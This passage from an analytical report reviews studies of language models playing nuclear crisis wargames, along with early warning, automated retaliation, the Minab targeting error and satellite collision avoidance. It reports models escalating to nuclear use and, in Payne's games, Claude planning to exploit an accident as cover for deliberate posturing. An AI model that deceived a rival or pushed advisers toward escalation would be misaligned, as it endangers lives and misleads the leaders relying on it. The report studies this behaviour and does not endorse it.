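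Developers replaced all the models in these two studies long ago, so the numbers describe only older models. The finding about human experts may stay relevant for longer. Experts who started out restrained usually stopped being so once people had died, so a model that escalates after an accident is not necessarily behaving very differently from a person.

### Nuclear use in 20 games out of 21

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested newer models, though these too now have successors. Payne, at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move and announced an intended action. Each then chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital, and was free to depart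 from what it had announced.

In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in limited strikes on military targets. The exception was a game that GPT-5.2 played against itself. In 76 per cent of games, a side went on to threaten the enemy's cities. Eight of the 30 options involved some concession, and no model chose any of them. The opponent de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear moves.

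Three games ended in all-out nuclear war, but only Gemini chose it deliberately. The other two resulted from accidents that Payne had built into the game. Whenever a model took a nuclear-level action, even just putting its forces on alert, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that the program would replace it with something up to three steps worse. Twice GPT-5.2 chose a lesser step and the program turned it into an attack on cities. Accidents happened in 86 per cent of games, which follows from the rate he set. If each nuclear-level action has a 10 per cent chance of going wrong, the chance of at least one accident in 20 such actions is

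1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

Only the side that suffered an accident knew it was one. It could say so in its public statement, much as Ukraine did after its drone crashed in Lithuania. But Payne gives several examples of models planning to exploit the confusion. Claude wrote that its accident "may actually provide cover for this deliberate nuclear posturing". A leader who took that advice would lose the best chance of calming the other side.

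GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. It lost all of the open-ended games and won three-quarters of those with a deadline. Time pressure may not explain the whole difference, because the two groups of games also had different storylines.

The game's rules favoured escalation. The side that chose the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a side that gained enough won outright. Threats against cities counted as 350 points on the game's scale until someone had used a nuclear weapon, and as 850 or more after that, so a first tactical strike more than doubled the weight of later threats. The models could see who was gaining territory but not these point values.

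The briefings also encouraged escalation. One warned that backing down would make allies defect, and another that failing to strike first meant "certain destruction". A model that uses nuclear weapons after reading these warnings may simply be playing the game as it was designed.

### Games with far less nuclear use

League and Dawson, two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, expected similar results from their own game but did not get them. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a border crisis between two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue. The models, which set their own aims and could describe any move they liked, carried out some nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. When the analysts gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, the two sides again avoided war, this time without any demonstrations.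 When the analysts then told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, the game went nuclear.

Each version was run only a few times. If there were three runs and the true chance of nuclear use in a game were 63 per cent, all three would still be peaceful about one time in 20 (0.37³ ≈ 0.05), so the peaceful runs are weak evidence of the actual rate. But if the chance were 95 per cent, as in Payne's tournament, three runs would all be peaceful only about once in 8,000 attempts. Even a few peaceful runs are therefore good evidence that something about the game or the model made nuclear use less likely than in Payne's tournament.

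The largest test so far comes from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and Scale AI, a company that also develops AI for the military. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation. They put each one to eight American and Chinese models, with different countries in the leading role, and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2 per cent of its answers. The models chose to threaten nuclear use much more often, in between 8 and 22 per cent of answers depending on the model.

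GPT-5.2 took part in both this test and the King's College tournament, so the choice of model cannot be the whole reason why the results look so different. Part of the reason is what each study counts. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, which gives two players some 31 choices per game. If each choice had an independent 2 per cent chance of being a nuclear attack, the share of games with at least one would be

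1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 0.47

or nearly half. To reach 95 per cent of games, the chance per choice would have to be about 9 per cent. Choices within a game are not really independent, so this is only a rough guide. But it suggests that the gap between the studies is closer to fivefold than to the almost fiftyfold gap between "95 per cent" and "under 2 per cent". It also shows how a small chance of a terrible recommendation adds up if people keep asking through a long crisis.

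### The model, its training text or the rules

Payne looks for the cause mainly in the models. In a scenario about keeping allies, Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against cities within 16 turns. GPT-5.2 played the same scenario against itself for 40 turns without going beyond a nuclear warning. He suggests that GPT-5.2 learned restraint from training in which people rated its answers, and that a deadline can override it. Jensen and colleagues also found large differences between models given identical questions. The Chinese model GLM threatened or used nuclear weapons in 23 per cent of its answers on escalation, compared with 8 per cent for ERNIE, also a Chinese model.

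A second explanation is the text models learn from. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) points out that the classic works on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, while much less has been written about ending a nuclear war or accepting defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on adversaries believing their threats. Their private doubts seldom reach the public record, so models learn mostly from the threats.

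What a model has read about a country apparently affects what it recommends to that country. In a set of Napoleonic games that League and Dawson ran, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. Jensen and colleagues found that models chose a nuclear threat or attack in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and in 10 per cent when advising the United States. Some answers for China cited its promise never to use nuclear weapons first. Such differences might be appropriate, since countries do have different policies.

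But the training text cannot be the whole explanation. Rivera and colleagues also tested GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training that makes a model follow instructions and avoid harm. About 7 per cent of its actions were nuclear, while the finished GPT-4 took no nuclear actions. The two versions had presumably learned from much the same text, so later training can suppress much of what a model learns from it.

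League and Dawson propose a third explanation, that the escalation comes from the game and especially from the goals it sets. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) provides the best support. It reports 320 games in which only the rules and the models varied. In the basic version, 65 per cent of games ended in war. Letting the players communicate cut this to 42.5 per cent, and adding more players raised it to 81 per cent. When the models knew the game would last exactly ten rounds, every game ended in war.

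Game theorists would expect that last result. Nobody can later punish an attack made in the final round, so a player loses less by attacking then. Each side can foresee this and has a reason to attack a round earlier, and the same reasoning applies to the round before that. This may also help explain why GPT-5.2 became so aggressive under a deadline. The models still differed under the same rules, with GPT-5 going to war in 96 per cent of its games.

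The evidence is mixed on whether giving models goals makes them more likely to escalate. When Rivera and colleagues removed the countries' goals from the neutral scenario, GPT-3.5 took fewer violent and nuclear actions, but no model's average escalation score changed significantly. In the carrier game, Lamparth and colleagues compared briefings with and without the president's priorities, which were to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation. GPT-3.5 was more likely to fire on the Chinese boats when given these priorities, despite the explicit instruction to avoid escalation.

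All three explanations are probably partly right. The simulation's rules determine whether aggression is rewarded, the model learns familiar moves from its training text, and later training affects how readily it chooses the extreme ones.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

League and Dawson want someone to run a few hundred games with a single scenario and a single model version that the developer cannot update partway through. The model would choose moves from a menu in half the games and write its own in the other half. Within each half, it would have an assigned goal in some games and choose its own goal in others. Each of the four combinations would have perhaps 100 games.

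Suppose models use nuclear weapons in about 80 of every 100 games when they are assigned a goal and in 10 of every 100 when they are not, whether or not they are given a menu of actions. The goal would then be the main cause. If the menu made the difference instead, the likely reason would be that listing a nuclear strike makes it seem like a normal option. If the rate stayed near 80 in every 100 games with or without a goal or a menu, the cause would probably be the model, its training text or something common to all the games, such as the scenario.

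An experiment on a single model, however, cannot separate the effect of its training text from the effects of its other features. To isolate the effect of the text, researchers could give some copies of a model extra training on accounts of compromise, ceasefires and tolerable defeats, and train the other copies on the same amount of unrelated text. If the first group escalated less in the same games, this would be direct evidence for Panda and Reddie's explanation.

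The model that adjudicates a game needs testing as well as the models that play it. In Rivera and colleagues' games, GPT-3.5 described the consequences of each day's moves, whichever model was playing. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, warns that when language models both play and adjudicate, their wording determines both what a player attempts and what happens in the simulated world. An adjudicator that describes every patrol as a provocation could cause an escalation that no player had chosen. Giving the same moves to several adjudicators, including people, would show how much the choice of adjudicator affects escalation.

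The newest results do not settle the question. When Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) announced the nuclear policy test on 3 December, the test still used only fixed menus of options, and no opponent replied to the model's choice. As a check on the menus, the researchers added "none of the above" in a small rerun, and models picked it in 19 per cent of the escalation questions. Most of the alternatives the models proposed combined the listed options or attached conditions to them.

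### How much better instructions help

If the instructions cause part of the escalation, better ones should reduce it. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated the neutral eight-country game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. They first lowered its "temperature", which controls how often a model picks a less likely word, from 1 to almost 0. This cut the average escalation score by 48 per cent, from 6.4 to 3.3.

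They then returned to the original temperature and changed the instructions instead. Asking the model to write down thoughts about de-escalation before acting cut the score by 57 per cent, to 2.8, and nuclear attacks fell from about six in ten games to none. A 50-word summary of research on escalation cut the score by only 8 per cent. Making a model consider de-escalation each turn apparently helps more than giving it general advice.

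Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict these models are premature. Their results show that the tendency to escalate is easy to change, at least in this model. This is only partly reassuring, because an officer in a hurry can leave out the sentence that curbs escalation, and one who wants aggressive options can ask for them. The score also ignores whether a country achieved its aims, so a model that gave in to every demand would score very well. Ten games are also too few to rule out rare disasters.

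A low temperature setting makes a model's answers more consistent, but not necessarily more cautious. Of the eight models Jensen and colleagues tested, Gemini gave the most consistent answers about escalation and also chose to use nuclear weapons most often.

### From a model's answer to a leader's decision

Panda and Reddie consider games between AI models a poor guide to human crises. They think wargames are useful because they show how people reason under pressure, so a game without people can only show how the software behaves. League and Dawson accept much of this but reply that people and AI will probably make future decisions together, so wargames should also be used to study the software's behaviour.

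Leaders are unlikely to hand the decision itself over to AI, and most nuclear-armed states have said they won't do so for nuclear weapons. Rautenbach, in *Play to prevent*, also expects the final say to stay mostly human, but he worries that AI's influence on it could be aggressive. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* likewise argues that AI will matter most by affecting how people think about escalation and risk.

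A model's advice can affect a decision to go to war even if no one follows it blindly. In the earlier calculation, a government should strike first if it thinks an enemy attack is at least 67 per cent likely. A president who puts the chance at 60 per cent will wait. Suppose the president's staff then draft a paper with a model's help and put the chance at 80 per cent. If the president gives that estimate and their own equal weight, the combined estimate is 70 per cent, and striking first now looks better.

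Models can also change which options a leader sees. Jensen and colleagues found that the five answers to the same escalation question all agreed only 43 per cent of the time. For 24 per cent of questions, a model recommended a nuclear threat or attack in some answers and something milder in others. Imagine that a model suggests a nuclear threat in one answer out of five, and that five offices each ask it once. The chance that at least one office receives the suggestion is

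1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67

Once a nuclear threat appears in a staff paper, other officials have to argue against it, and a conventional strike may start to look moderate by comparison. Offices that use the same model share its biases, so involving more of them does not necessarily add protection. There may be few steps between a chatbot's mistake and a military operation, as shown by the report that nearly led to the boarding of a Chinese ship.

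The political theorist Toni Erskine argues in *Before Algorithmic Armageddon* (2024) that people may come to treat a decision-support system as if it could bear some of the responsibility for going to war, which would weaken their own restraint. Officials may also find it easier to recommend force when they can cite the software's assessment, and harder to justify a decision that went against it.

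The 95 per cent figure should not be applied to real crises, because it depends heavily on one game's rules and briefings. The models' sensitivity to goals and deadlines probably does apply, since military staffs seldom ask for advice without stating an objective and crises tend to come with deadlines. "Settle this dispute on our terms" is close to what a government in a crisis might ask for, so the version of League and Dawson's game that ended in nuclear use is in that respect more realistic than the two that ended peacefully.

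Staff can take simple precautions, such as asking the model the same question several times, reporting any disagreement between the answers, and writing down their own options before they look at the model's. Matlin argues that games run with language models should not inform military planning or crisis response without an auditable safety case, meaning a documented argument that others can check. He says the proper use of these games for now is to expose the models' weaknesses.

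How a model's advice affects human decisions is still the least tested part of the chain. Researchers could measure this by giving officers the same crisis file, with options drafted either by people alone or with a model's help, and comparing what the officers recommend. Jensen and colleagues list studies of this general kind as future work.

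## How automation could make accidental war less likely

Software could help keep leaders from going to war by giving them better information, though it can also push them towards war with bad advice. It could let weapons wait longer before firing, make defences more reliable and make agreements easier to check. Practical evidence supports some of these benefits, but others have only been argued for.

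### Earlier and clearer warning

The longer officers take to check whether a missile alarm is real, the less time leaders have to decide what to do. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Michael Horowitz argues that software able to recognise a launch sooner could give leaders more time, and that they would think more carefully under less pressure. Suppose a missile takes 15 minutes to arrive, checking the alarm takes eight and carrying out an order takes five. Leaders then have two minutes to decide. If software cuts the checking to three minutes, they have seven.

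Software could also filter out false alarms. The imaginary warning system described earlier caught the one real attack in a million days but gave about 1,000 false alarms. If software compared its data with other sensors and dismissed nine in ten of the false alarms without missing the attack, the chance that an alarm was real would rise from 0.1 per cent to about 1 per cent. Officers should still doubt almost every alarm, but they would have only a tenth as many false alarms to mistake for an attack.

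It would be hard to know in advance whether such software worked. Developers have no collection of past nuclear attacks to train it on, so they would have to use simulated ones. Horowitz adds that an enemy might hack or deceive the software. A military that trusted it completely might also remove the watch officers, who could doubt a false alarm as Petrov did.

The evidence is better for simpler tasks. Since 2014, many American F-16 fighters have carried a system that takes control and pulls up when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, and the US Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots. Similar systems could prevent some of the collisions that lead to crises. The F-16 record is weaker evidence for systems that must interpret an enemy's actions, because an enemy will try to deceive them.

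### Machines that can afford to wait

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, made the best-known argument that machines could use force with more restraint than people in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). A soldier who waits to see whether an approaching car contains a bomb may die, but a robot has no life to protect, so its owner can program it to wait, move closer, or even take the first hit before firing. Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", software that would check each planned attack against the laws of war and block any that broke them. He expected robots to behave better than frightened or angry people, though not perfectly. He cited a 2006 US Army survey in Iraq in which about one in ten soldiers and marines admitted mistreating civilians or their property.

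The same reasoning applies to a ship that detects an unknown aircraft approaching. Let *q* be the chance that the aircraft is hostile, *L* the loss if it is hostile and the ship waits, and *K* the cost of shooting down an innocent one. Firing has the lower expected cost when

*q* > *K* ÷ (*K* + *L*)

If *K* = 100 and the ship has a large crew, so *L* = 300, the captain should fire once the aircraft is more than 25 per cent likely to be hostile. If the ship is a cheap uncrewed boat and *L* = 20, the threshold rises to 83 per cent. In a case like the *Vincennes*, an uncrewed boat could have let the airliner come much closer.

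However, *L* is small only if the owner can spare the machine and it is protecting nothing else. An uncrewed boat escorting an aircraft carrier is protecting thousands of people. Removing the crew lets an owner hold fire but doesn't require it, and in the flash-war argument owners program uncrewed drone swarms to fire early. A rival who knows that the boats will hold fire can also come close enough to seize them. Waiting helps only if the machine can use the extra time to identify what is approaching, and critics such as the computer scientist Noel Sharkey doubted from the start that it could.

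### Defences that stop an attack

A defence that destroys incoming missiles can save leaders from having to respond to mass deaths. On the night of 13–14 April 2024, Iran launched more than 300 drones and missiles at Israel, which said that it and its partners had stopped 99 per cent of them. Nobody died, though debris badly injured a seven-year-old girl. President Joe Biden urged Israel's prime minister to "take the win". Five days later, Israel carried out a small strike on an air-defence site near Isfahan.

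On 1 October that year, Iran fired about 200 ballistic missiles, and dozens got through, many of them landing on an airbase. Israel replied more than three weeks later, this time hitting air defences and missile factories in several provinces. The contrast fits the idea that a successful defence makes a milder response easier. But October was also Iran's second attack, and by then Israel had badly weakened Iran's ally Hezbollah, so a harsher reply was likely anyway. Both defences used software to track the missiles and work out where to intercept them, with people supervising.

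A good defence can also make its owner more willing to attack. In the earlier calculation, a government strikes first if it thinks the chance of an enemy attack is above *c* ÷ (*c* + *d* − *m*), where *c*, *d* and *m* are its losses if only it strikes, only the enemy does, or both do. With losses of 50, 100 and 75, the threshold was 0.67. A defence that halves all three losses leaves the threshold unchanged. But if the defence can handle a weak retaliation and not a full surprise attack, the losses might become 20, 90 and 60. The threshold would then fall to 20 ÷ 50, or 0.4, so the government would strike first even when it thought an enemy attack was less likely.

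The United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences by treaty in 1972 partly because of this danger. Defences around airbases and command posts are less of a problem because they mainly reduce the loss from being struck first, which raises the threshold.

### Limits that a crew cannot ignore

On 27 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane and killed its pilot, Rudolf Anderson. Two generals had given the order after failing to reach their commander, and Moscow had not approved it. President Kennedy decided not to retaliate at once, although his advisers had earlier favoured bombing the missile site if a U-2 was shot down. If the launcher had needed a code from Moscow, the officers could not have fired it without Moscow's approval.

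In the early 1960s the United States began fitting its nuclear weapons in Europe with permissive action links, electronic locks that prevent anyone from arming a weapon without the right code. Software could similarly limit less destructive weapons, for example by stopping a drone from crossing a border or firing more than a set number of missiles. A properly built lock would enforce these limits even if a tired or angry crew tried to break them.

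Software will follow a bad rule just as reliably, though. On the same day in 1962, American ships dropped small signalling charges on the Soviet submarine *B-59* to make it surface. The captain thought war might have begun and, by some accounts, wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo until a fellow officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it. Software programmed to return fire would probably have treated the charges as an attack. A lock on the torpedo would have been safer than either the captain or the software, but the submarine could not have used the torpedo if it had lost contact in a real war. Militaries often leave their commanders some freedom for this reason.

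The argument also works only for limits built into a weapon's controls. An instruction to a language model is a much weaker limit. In the simulated carrier crisis, for example, GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire after being given priorities that included avoiding escalation.

### Watching an agreement, and knowing the other side's software

Sensors can help rivals keep an agreement by making it hard to break in secret. After Egypt and Israel agreed in 1975 to pull their forces apart in the Sinai desert, American civilians ran a network of sensors at two mountain passes that an army would have needed to use. The devices picked up the sound and vibration of vehicles, so neither side had to fear an unseen advance or launch an attack because of a rumour. The arrangement lasted until after the two countries made peace.

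A later mission in eastern Ukraine was less successful. From 2014, international monitors flew camera drones over the ceasefire line, but fighters jammed the drones and shot at them, and the ceasefire violations continued. Monitoring can correct a mistaken fear, but it cannot restrain a government that has decided to attack, as Russia did in 2022. The same equipment can also find targets. Horowitz describes how drones watching a country's mobile nuclear missiles could make that country afraid of losing the missiles.

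Counting tanks is also much easier than finding out what a rival's software will do. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports an experiment on whether knowing about a rival's AI matters. In early 2023, CSIS ran two wargames with 29 players, each of whom had at least ten years' experience in national security. They all played Green, a nuclear-armed country whose ally, Orange, was in a maritime dispute with Purple, which also had nuclear weapons. The organisers randomly divided the players into two groups. One received an estimate of Purple's AI capabilities, which were about equal to Green's, while the other knew that Purple had AI but not how much it had or how it used it.

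Purple's moves were fixed in advance and became more aggressive in each of three rounds. In the first round, players chose three responses from a menu of 24 that included diplomatic, economic and military measures. In the second, Purple fired missiles at Orange, killing about 20 of its troops and four Green advisers. In the third, Purple struck Green's satellites, warning radars and airfields, and threatened to use nuclear weapons. After each attack, players chose a military response, decided which part of Purple's command network to target, and rated the risk of nuclear escalation.

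Players who knew little about Purple's AI and those who knew more did not differ significantly in their overall approach to the crisis or in how they judged the nuclear risk. But in the last round, the less-informed group chose stronger conventional attacks, while the better-informed group preferred limited ones. The less-informed players wanted to make up for what they did not know. There was a hint of the same pattern in the first round, when they chose mid-level responses 23 times, compared with 14 for the better-informed group. If the effect is real, telling a rival something about one's military software could make the rival's response milder.

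CSIS treats the similarities between the groups as evidence that AI is not inherently escalatory, but the experiment provides little support for this. Both groups faced a rival with AI, so their choices could not be compared with those of players facing a rival without it. The players also did not use AI themselves. Large effects can also be hard to detect in small groups. A test with about 15 people in each group would more often than not miss a doubling, from 30 to 60 per cent, in the share of players choosing a harsh response.

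Some players argued that a rival's software would be unlikely to mistake extra surveillance flights for preparations for war, because it would have learned from past data in which such flights were common and wars were rare. But because wars were rare in that data, the software may also fail to recognise a real attack.

### The Soviet Perimeter system

A machine that automatically retaliates for a nuclear attack could remove one reason for leaders to launch in haste. A leader who is warned of incoming missiles may feel forced to launch before they land, because afterwards there may be nobody left to give the order. If retaliation is certain even if the leader is killed, it is safer to wait and find out whether the warning is real.

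The Soviet Union built Perimeter for this purpose, and it apparently entered service in 1985. According to Horowitz, accounts disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet military ever fully deployed it. The journalist David Hoffman, in *The Dead Hand* (2009), describes it as only partly automatic. In a crisis, leaders would switch it on. It would monitor sensors for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and check whether it could still reach the military's high command. If it detected explosions and received no answer, it would pass launch authority to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could fire command rockets, which would fly over the country and transmit launch orders to the surviving missiles. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said that Perimeter still existed and was on duty.

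Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on Perimeter, argued that the system made the country's leaders less likely to launch nuclear weapons because of a false alarm. Perimeter was designed to allow retaliation even if an attack killed them, so a leader who doubted a warning could turn it on and wait. The Soviet government kept the system secret from the United States, so it could hardly have deterred an American attack, and its main benefit would have been to calm Soviet leaders.

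A rough calculation can weigh this benefit against the risk that Perimeter itself causes a mistaken launch. Suppose a severe crisis has a 1 in 100 chance of producing a convincing false alarm, and that without Perimeter, a leader would launch in response to one such alarm in ten. The risk of a mistaken launch is then 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. If, with Perimeter, the leader would launch in response to only one in 100, that risk falls to 0.0001. Perimeter therefore makes the crisis safer if its own chance of causing a mistaken launch is below 0.0009, or 9 in 10,000, but nobody outside Russia knows whether it is.

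One event could satisfy both of Perimeter's conditions, so they may not work as independent checks. The accidental explosion of a single warhead near Moscow might trigger the sensors and cut off the high command. The officers in the bunker would then be the last safeguard, with almost no information and, presumably, a strong expectation that the war had started. A conventional attack on command links could remove one of the two checks. CSIS warns that forces attacking a rival's networks must avoid blinding the rival so badly that they set off such a system.

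### Trust in the software and trust in the missiles

Horowitz tries to explain when governments would take such risks with AI. He divides the history of a new technology into three periods by how people's trust in it compares with how well it works. At first, people overrate it, and automation bias is at its worst. After some failures, their trust falls too far, and they keep doubting the technology even as it improves. With enough experience, their expectations match its performance.

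Too little trust in a technology can also be dangerous. Horowitz gives the example of Union generals in the American Civil War, who preferred familiar rifles to faster-loading ones that already worked well. Over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, an automatic warning system told the crew of a Russian airliner to climb, while an air traffic controller told them to descend. They obeyed the controller and hit a cargo plane whose crew had followed the automatic system's instruction to descend. All 71 people on the two aircraft died. Officers might similarly ignore a reliable system that had correctly identified a missile warning as false. But Horowitz thinks a little distrust may be useful in missile warning, as protection against automation bias.

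The three periods are a conceptual model, and Horowitz says there is too little evidence on AI in nuclear forces to test it. Software that changes every few months may also keep users from reaching the third period, since experience with one version may not apply to the next.

His second claim, which is easier to compare with what governments have done, is that a state is less likely to take dangerous risks with AI the more confident it is that its nuclear forces would survive an attack. The United States, which has submarines that are very hard to find, decided to keep crews aboard its new B-21 bomber. Robin Rand, the general in charge of the bomber force in 2016, said he liked "the man in the loop", especially for nuclear missions.

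Russia has taken more risks, developing Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear-armed torpedo, and considering uncrewed nuclear bombers. Yet it has thousands of warheads, many of them on submarines and mobile launchers, so Horowitz explains its interest in these weapons partly by the weakness of its conventional forces. The Soviet Union also had a huge arsenal when it built Perimeter, but its leaders feared that American missiles in West Germany, only minutes away, could kill them before they gave an order. A state's confidence that its leaders would survive an attack may therefore matter as much as its confidence that its missiles would.

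North Korea, which has a small arsenal, fits the claim better. Its 2022 nuclear law requires a strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the command of its nuclear forces. The law does not specify whether a machine or officers with advance orders would launch the strike. Horowitz suggests that Pakistan might also be tempted, but there is little public sign of this. In 2013, Pakistan was the first country to call for a ban on autonomous weapons.

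Vulnerability can push a government towards automation, but it is clearly not the only thing that matters. China is the hardest case for the theory. For decades it had a small and vulnerable arsenal, yet it kept most of its warheads separate from its missiles and accepted that it would respond slowly. Its leaders seem to have cared more about keeping control than about responding quickly, at least then. American officials say China is now building the means to launch on warning, even as its arsenal becomes larger and more secure.

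### Whether leaders would hand over the decision

In *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, the American defence analyst Singer (2026) argues that no government will let a machine decide to launch nuclear weapons, mainly because leaders do not give up the most important decision they could ever make. He thinks authoritarian leaders would be even less willing. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can order a launch, and a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none for nuclear decisions. Singer adds that militaries want AI to find targets that move and hide, whereas they have usually chosen their nuclear targets in advance.

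Horowitz is less sure about authoritarian leaders, because they often distrust their own officers. A leader who fears that soldiers might refuse an order to launch could want fewer of them involved in carrying it out. The two views are compatible if such a leader automates how orders are carried out but keeps the decision to launch. Perimeter partly supports Singer's view, since Soviet planners considered a fully automatic version and did not adopt it. But they approved a system that could leave the decision to a few officers in a bunker, so fear can push leaders to give up more control than they would like.

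Singer still believes that AI is making war more likely. Governments are racing for it because they think the winner will take everything, and the race makes each of them feel less secure. They cannot count a rival's AI the way they count ships, so they may badly misjudge its strength. Gliding missiles that steer around defences could also leave less than ten minutes for a decision, instead of 15 to 30. How much time is lost depends on the defender's sensors, because ground radars detect a low-flying glider late, while satellites can detect the heat of its launch rocket as early as any other missile's.

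Zachary Burdette, Karl Mueller and two colleagues at RAND are more optimistic in *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War* (2025). They write that AI could shift the balance of power, tempt a state to attack before a rival pulls ahead, make aggression easier, or cause unrest at home that leaders try to deflect by provoking conflict abroad. It could also take unintended military actions or give leaders wrong or overly aggressive advice, and these last two are the most direct routes to accidental war. The researchers think none of the six is likely to trigger a major war directly, because leaders usually try to manage crises, nuclear weapons discourage aggression, and human oversight and other safeguards remain.

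The long record of incidents that ended without war supports them. But automation could weaken some of these restraints, particularly oversight, which may become a formality when people have only seconds to check a machine's output. Their conclusion also covers only major wars, so a brief border war that neither government wanted would not contradict it.

### The school in Minab

Automation might also reduce the pressure for revenge by reducing the number of people killed by mistake. There is some evidence that such deaths lead to revenge. Luke Condra and colleagues found in 2010 that when international forces in Afghanistan killed civilians, insurgent attacks in the area rose over the following weeks. It is harder to show that automation makes such deaths less common.

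On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, American missiles hit a primary school in the town of Minab. More than 150 people died, 123 of them children, according to Vedomosti's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Russian summary of a Bloomberg investigation. The American military had listed the site as part of a naval base. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that an analyst had noticed changes there in 2019 but recorded them in a tool not connected to the main target database. That database dates from the 1980s, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule. The missiles apparently hit the building they were aimed at, so better precision would not have helped.

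Accounts of AI's role in the mistake have changed. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that human error was a more likely cause than new technology. In July, The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relayed a CNN report that officials had ignored the targeting platform's warnings to recheck old intelligence in order to save time. In September, Pentagon investigators listed overreliance on AI among the causes, along with poor intelligence and old images. CCTV's report on their findings, *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), adds that some staff had expected the Maven system to flag outdated information. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it.

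These accounts come largely from anonymous officials, and the Pentagon has not released its review. The accounts may be compatible, since people who expect software to catch old data have less reason to check it themselves. None of them shows that AI invented the target. The failure was in the data and the checking, and better software could have helped with both. An automatic comparison with public maps might have found the school, and The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want such checks. But the warnings CNN described would have been enough if someone had been required to deal with them before the strike.

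Faster targeting can also increase the number of mistakes even if the error rate falls. Suppose planners working by hand attack 3,000 targets and get two in every 1,000 wrong, making six mistakes. If software halves the error rate but lets them attack 13,000 targets, they make 13 mistakes.

A UN fact-finding mission went further than the Pentagon's investigators and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The mission called the strike an indiscriminate attack. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thought the mission could have argued its case more convincingly.

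The strike came after the war had begun, so it cannot show whether a similar mistake would start one. Between countries still at peace, whether such a mistake led to war could depend largely on how quickly the government responsible admitted it. Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States had hit the school, according to CCTV, but by late September the government had still not publicly accepted responsibility. Targeting software can record which data its users saw and who approved each strike. This record could help persuade a rival that the deaths were a mistake, if the government was willing to share it.

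## Automation in space

Records of what a machine did are especially useful in orbit, where investigators usually cannot recover the wreckage. Software already steers thousands of satellites past each other with little human involvement. The resulting disputes have so far been diplomatic. But the major powers also fly military satellites close to those of their rivals, and the United States may put weapons in orbit that would have only minutes to fire.

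### Why satellites steer themselves

A satellite in low orbit travels at about 7.5 kilometres a second and stays within range of a single ground station for only about ten minutes at a time. Operators can build more stations or relay messages through other satellites, but there are too many close passes between objects in orbit for people to handle one by one. SpaceX (2026) told American regulators that its nearly 10,000 Starlink internet satellites made 207,152 avoidance manoeuvres in the six months to the end of May, or one every 76 seconds.

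Hardly any of these manoeuvres prevented an actual collision. SpaceX moves a satellite when the chance of a collision is above 3 in 10 million, whereas the usual industry threshold is 1 in 10,000. If every manoeuvre had removed a risk of exactly 3 in 10 million, then without them SpaceX could have expected

207,152 × 0.0000003 ≈ 0.06

collisions in six months, or one in about eight years. The true figure is probably higher, because some of the risks were well above the threshold. SpaceX had also lowered its threshold by 2025, and de Selding, in *Starlink performed 144,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers between December and May*, noted that this made it hard to tell from the rising totals how much more dangerous orbit had become.

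Automatic collision avoidance starts with tracking. A US Space Force squadron keeps a catalogue of objects in orbit, and satellite operators send the squadron each satellite's expected path, with an estimate of the uncertainty. Every eight hours the squadron compares these paths to find close passes. According to The Space Review's *The Starlink-China Space Station near-collision* (2022), Starlink satellites receive the tracking data, and their software calculates the risk and plans any manoeuvre without human input beyond supervision. SpaceX then has to share the new path, or the next comparison will use an old one.

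This works well if only one of the two satellites moves. If both are heading for the same point and each one's software picks at random whether to climb or descend by a kilometre, half the time they make the same choice and stay on course to collide. Airliners' warning systems avoid this by coordinating by radio so that one aircraft climbs and the other descends, but satellites with different owners generally have no such link. SpaceX instead agrees with some operators on who moves when. If another satellite is passing through Starlink's orbits, its operator has the first chance to move, well in advance, and SpaceX moves later if the risk remains.

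Operators must be able to contact each other to make such agreements, and SpaceX complains that Chinese and Russian operators often share neither their satellites' paths nor their contact details. In those six months, Starlink satellites moved about 7,000 times to avoid five Chinese satellites, one of them from the Yaogan series, which Western analysts consider military. Almost none of these encounters drew public comment.

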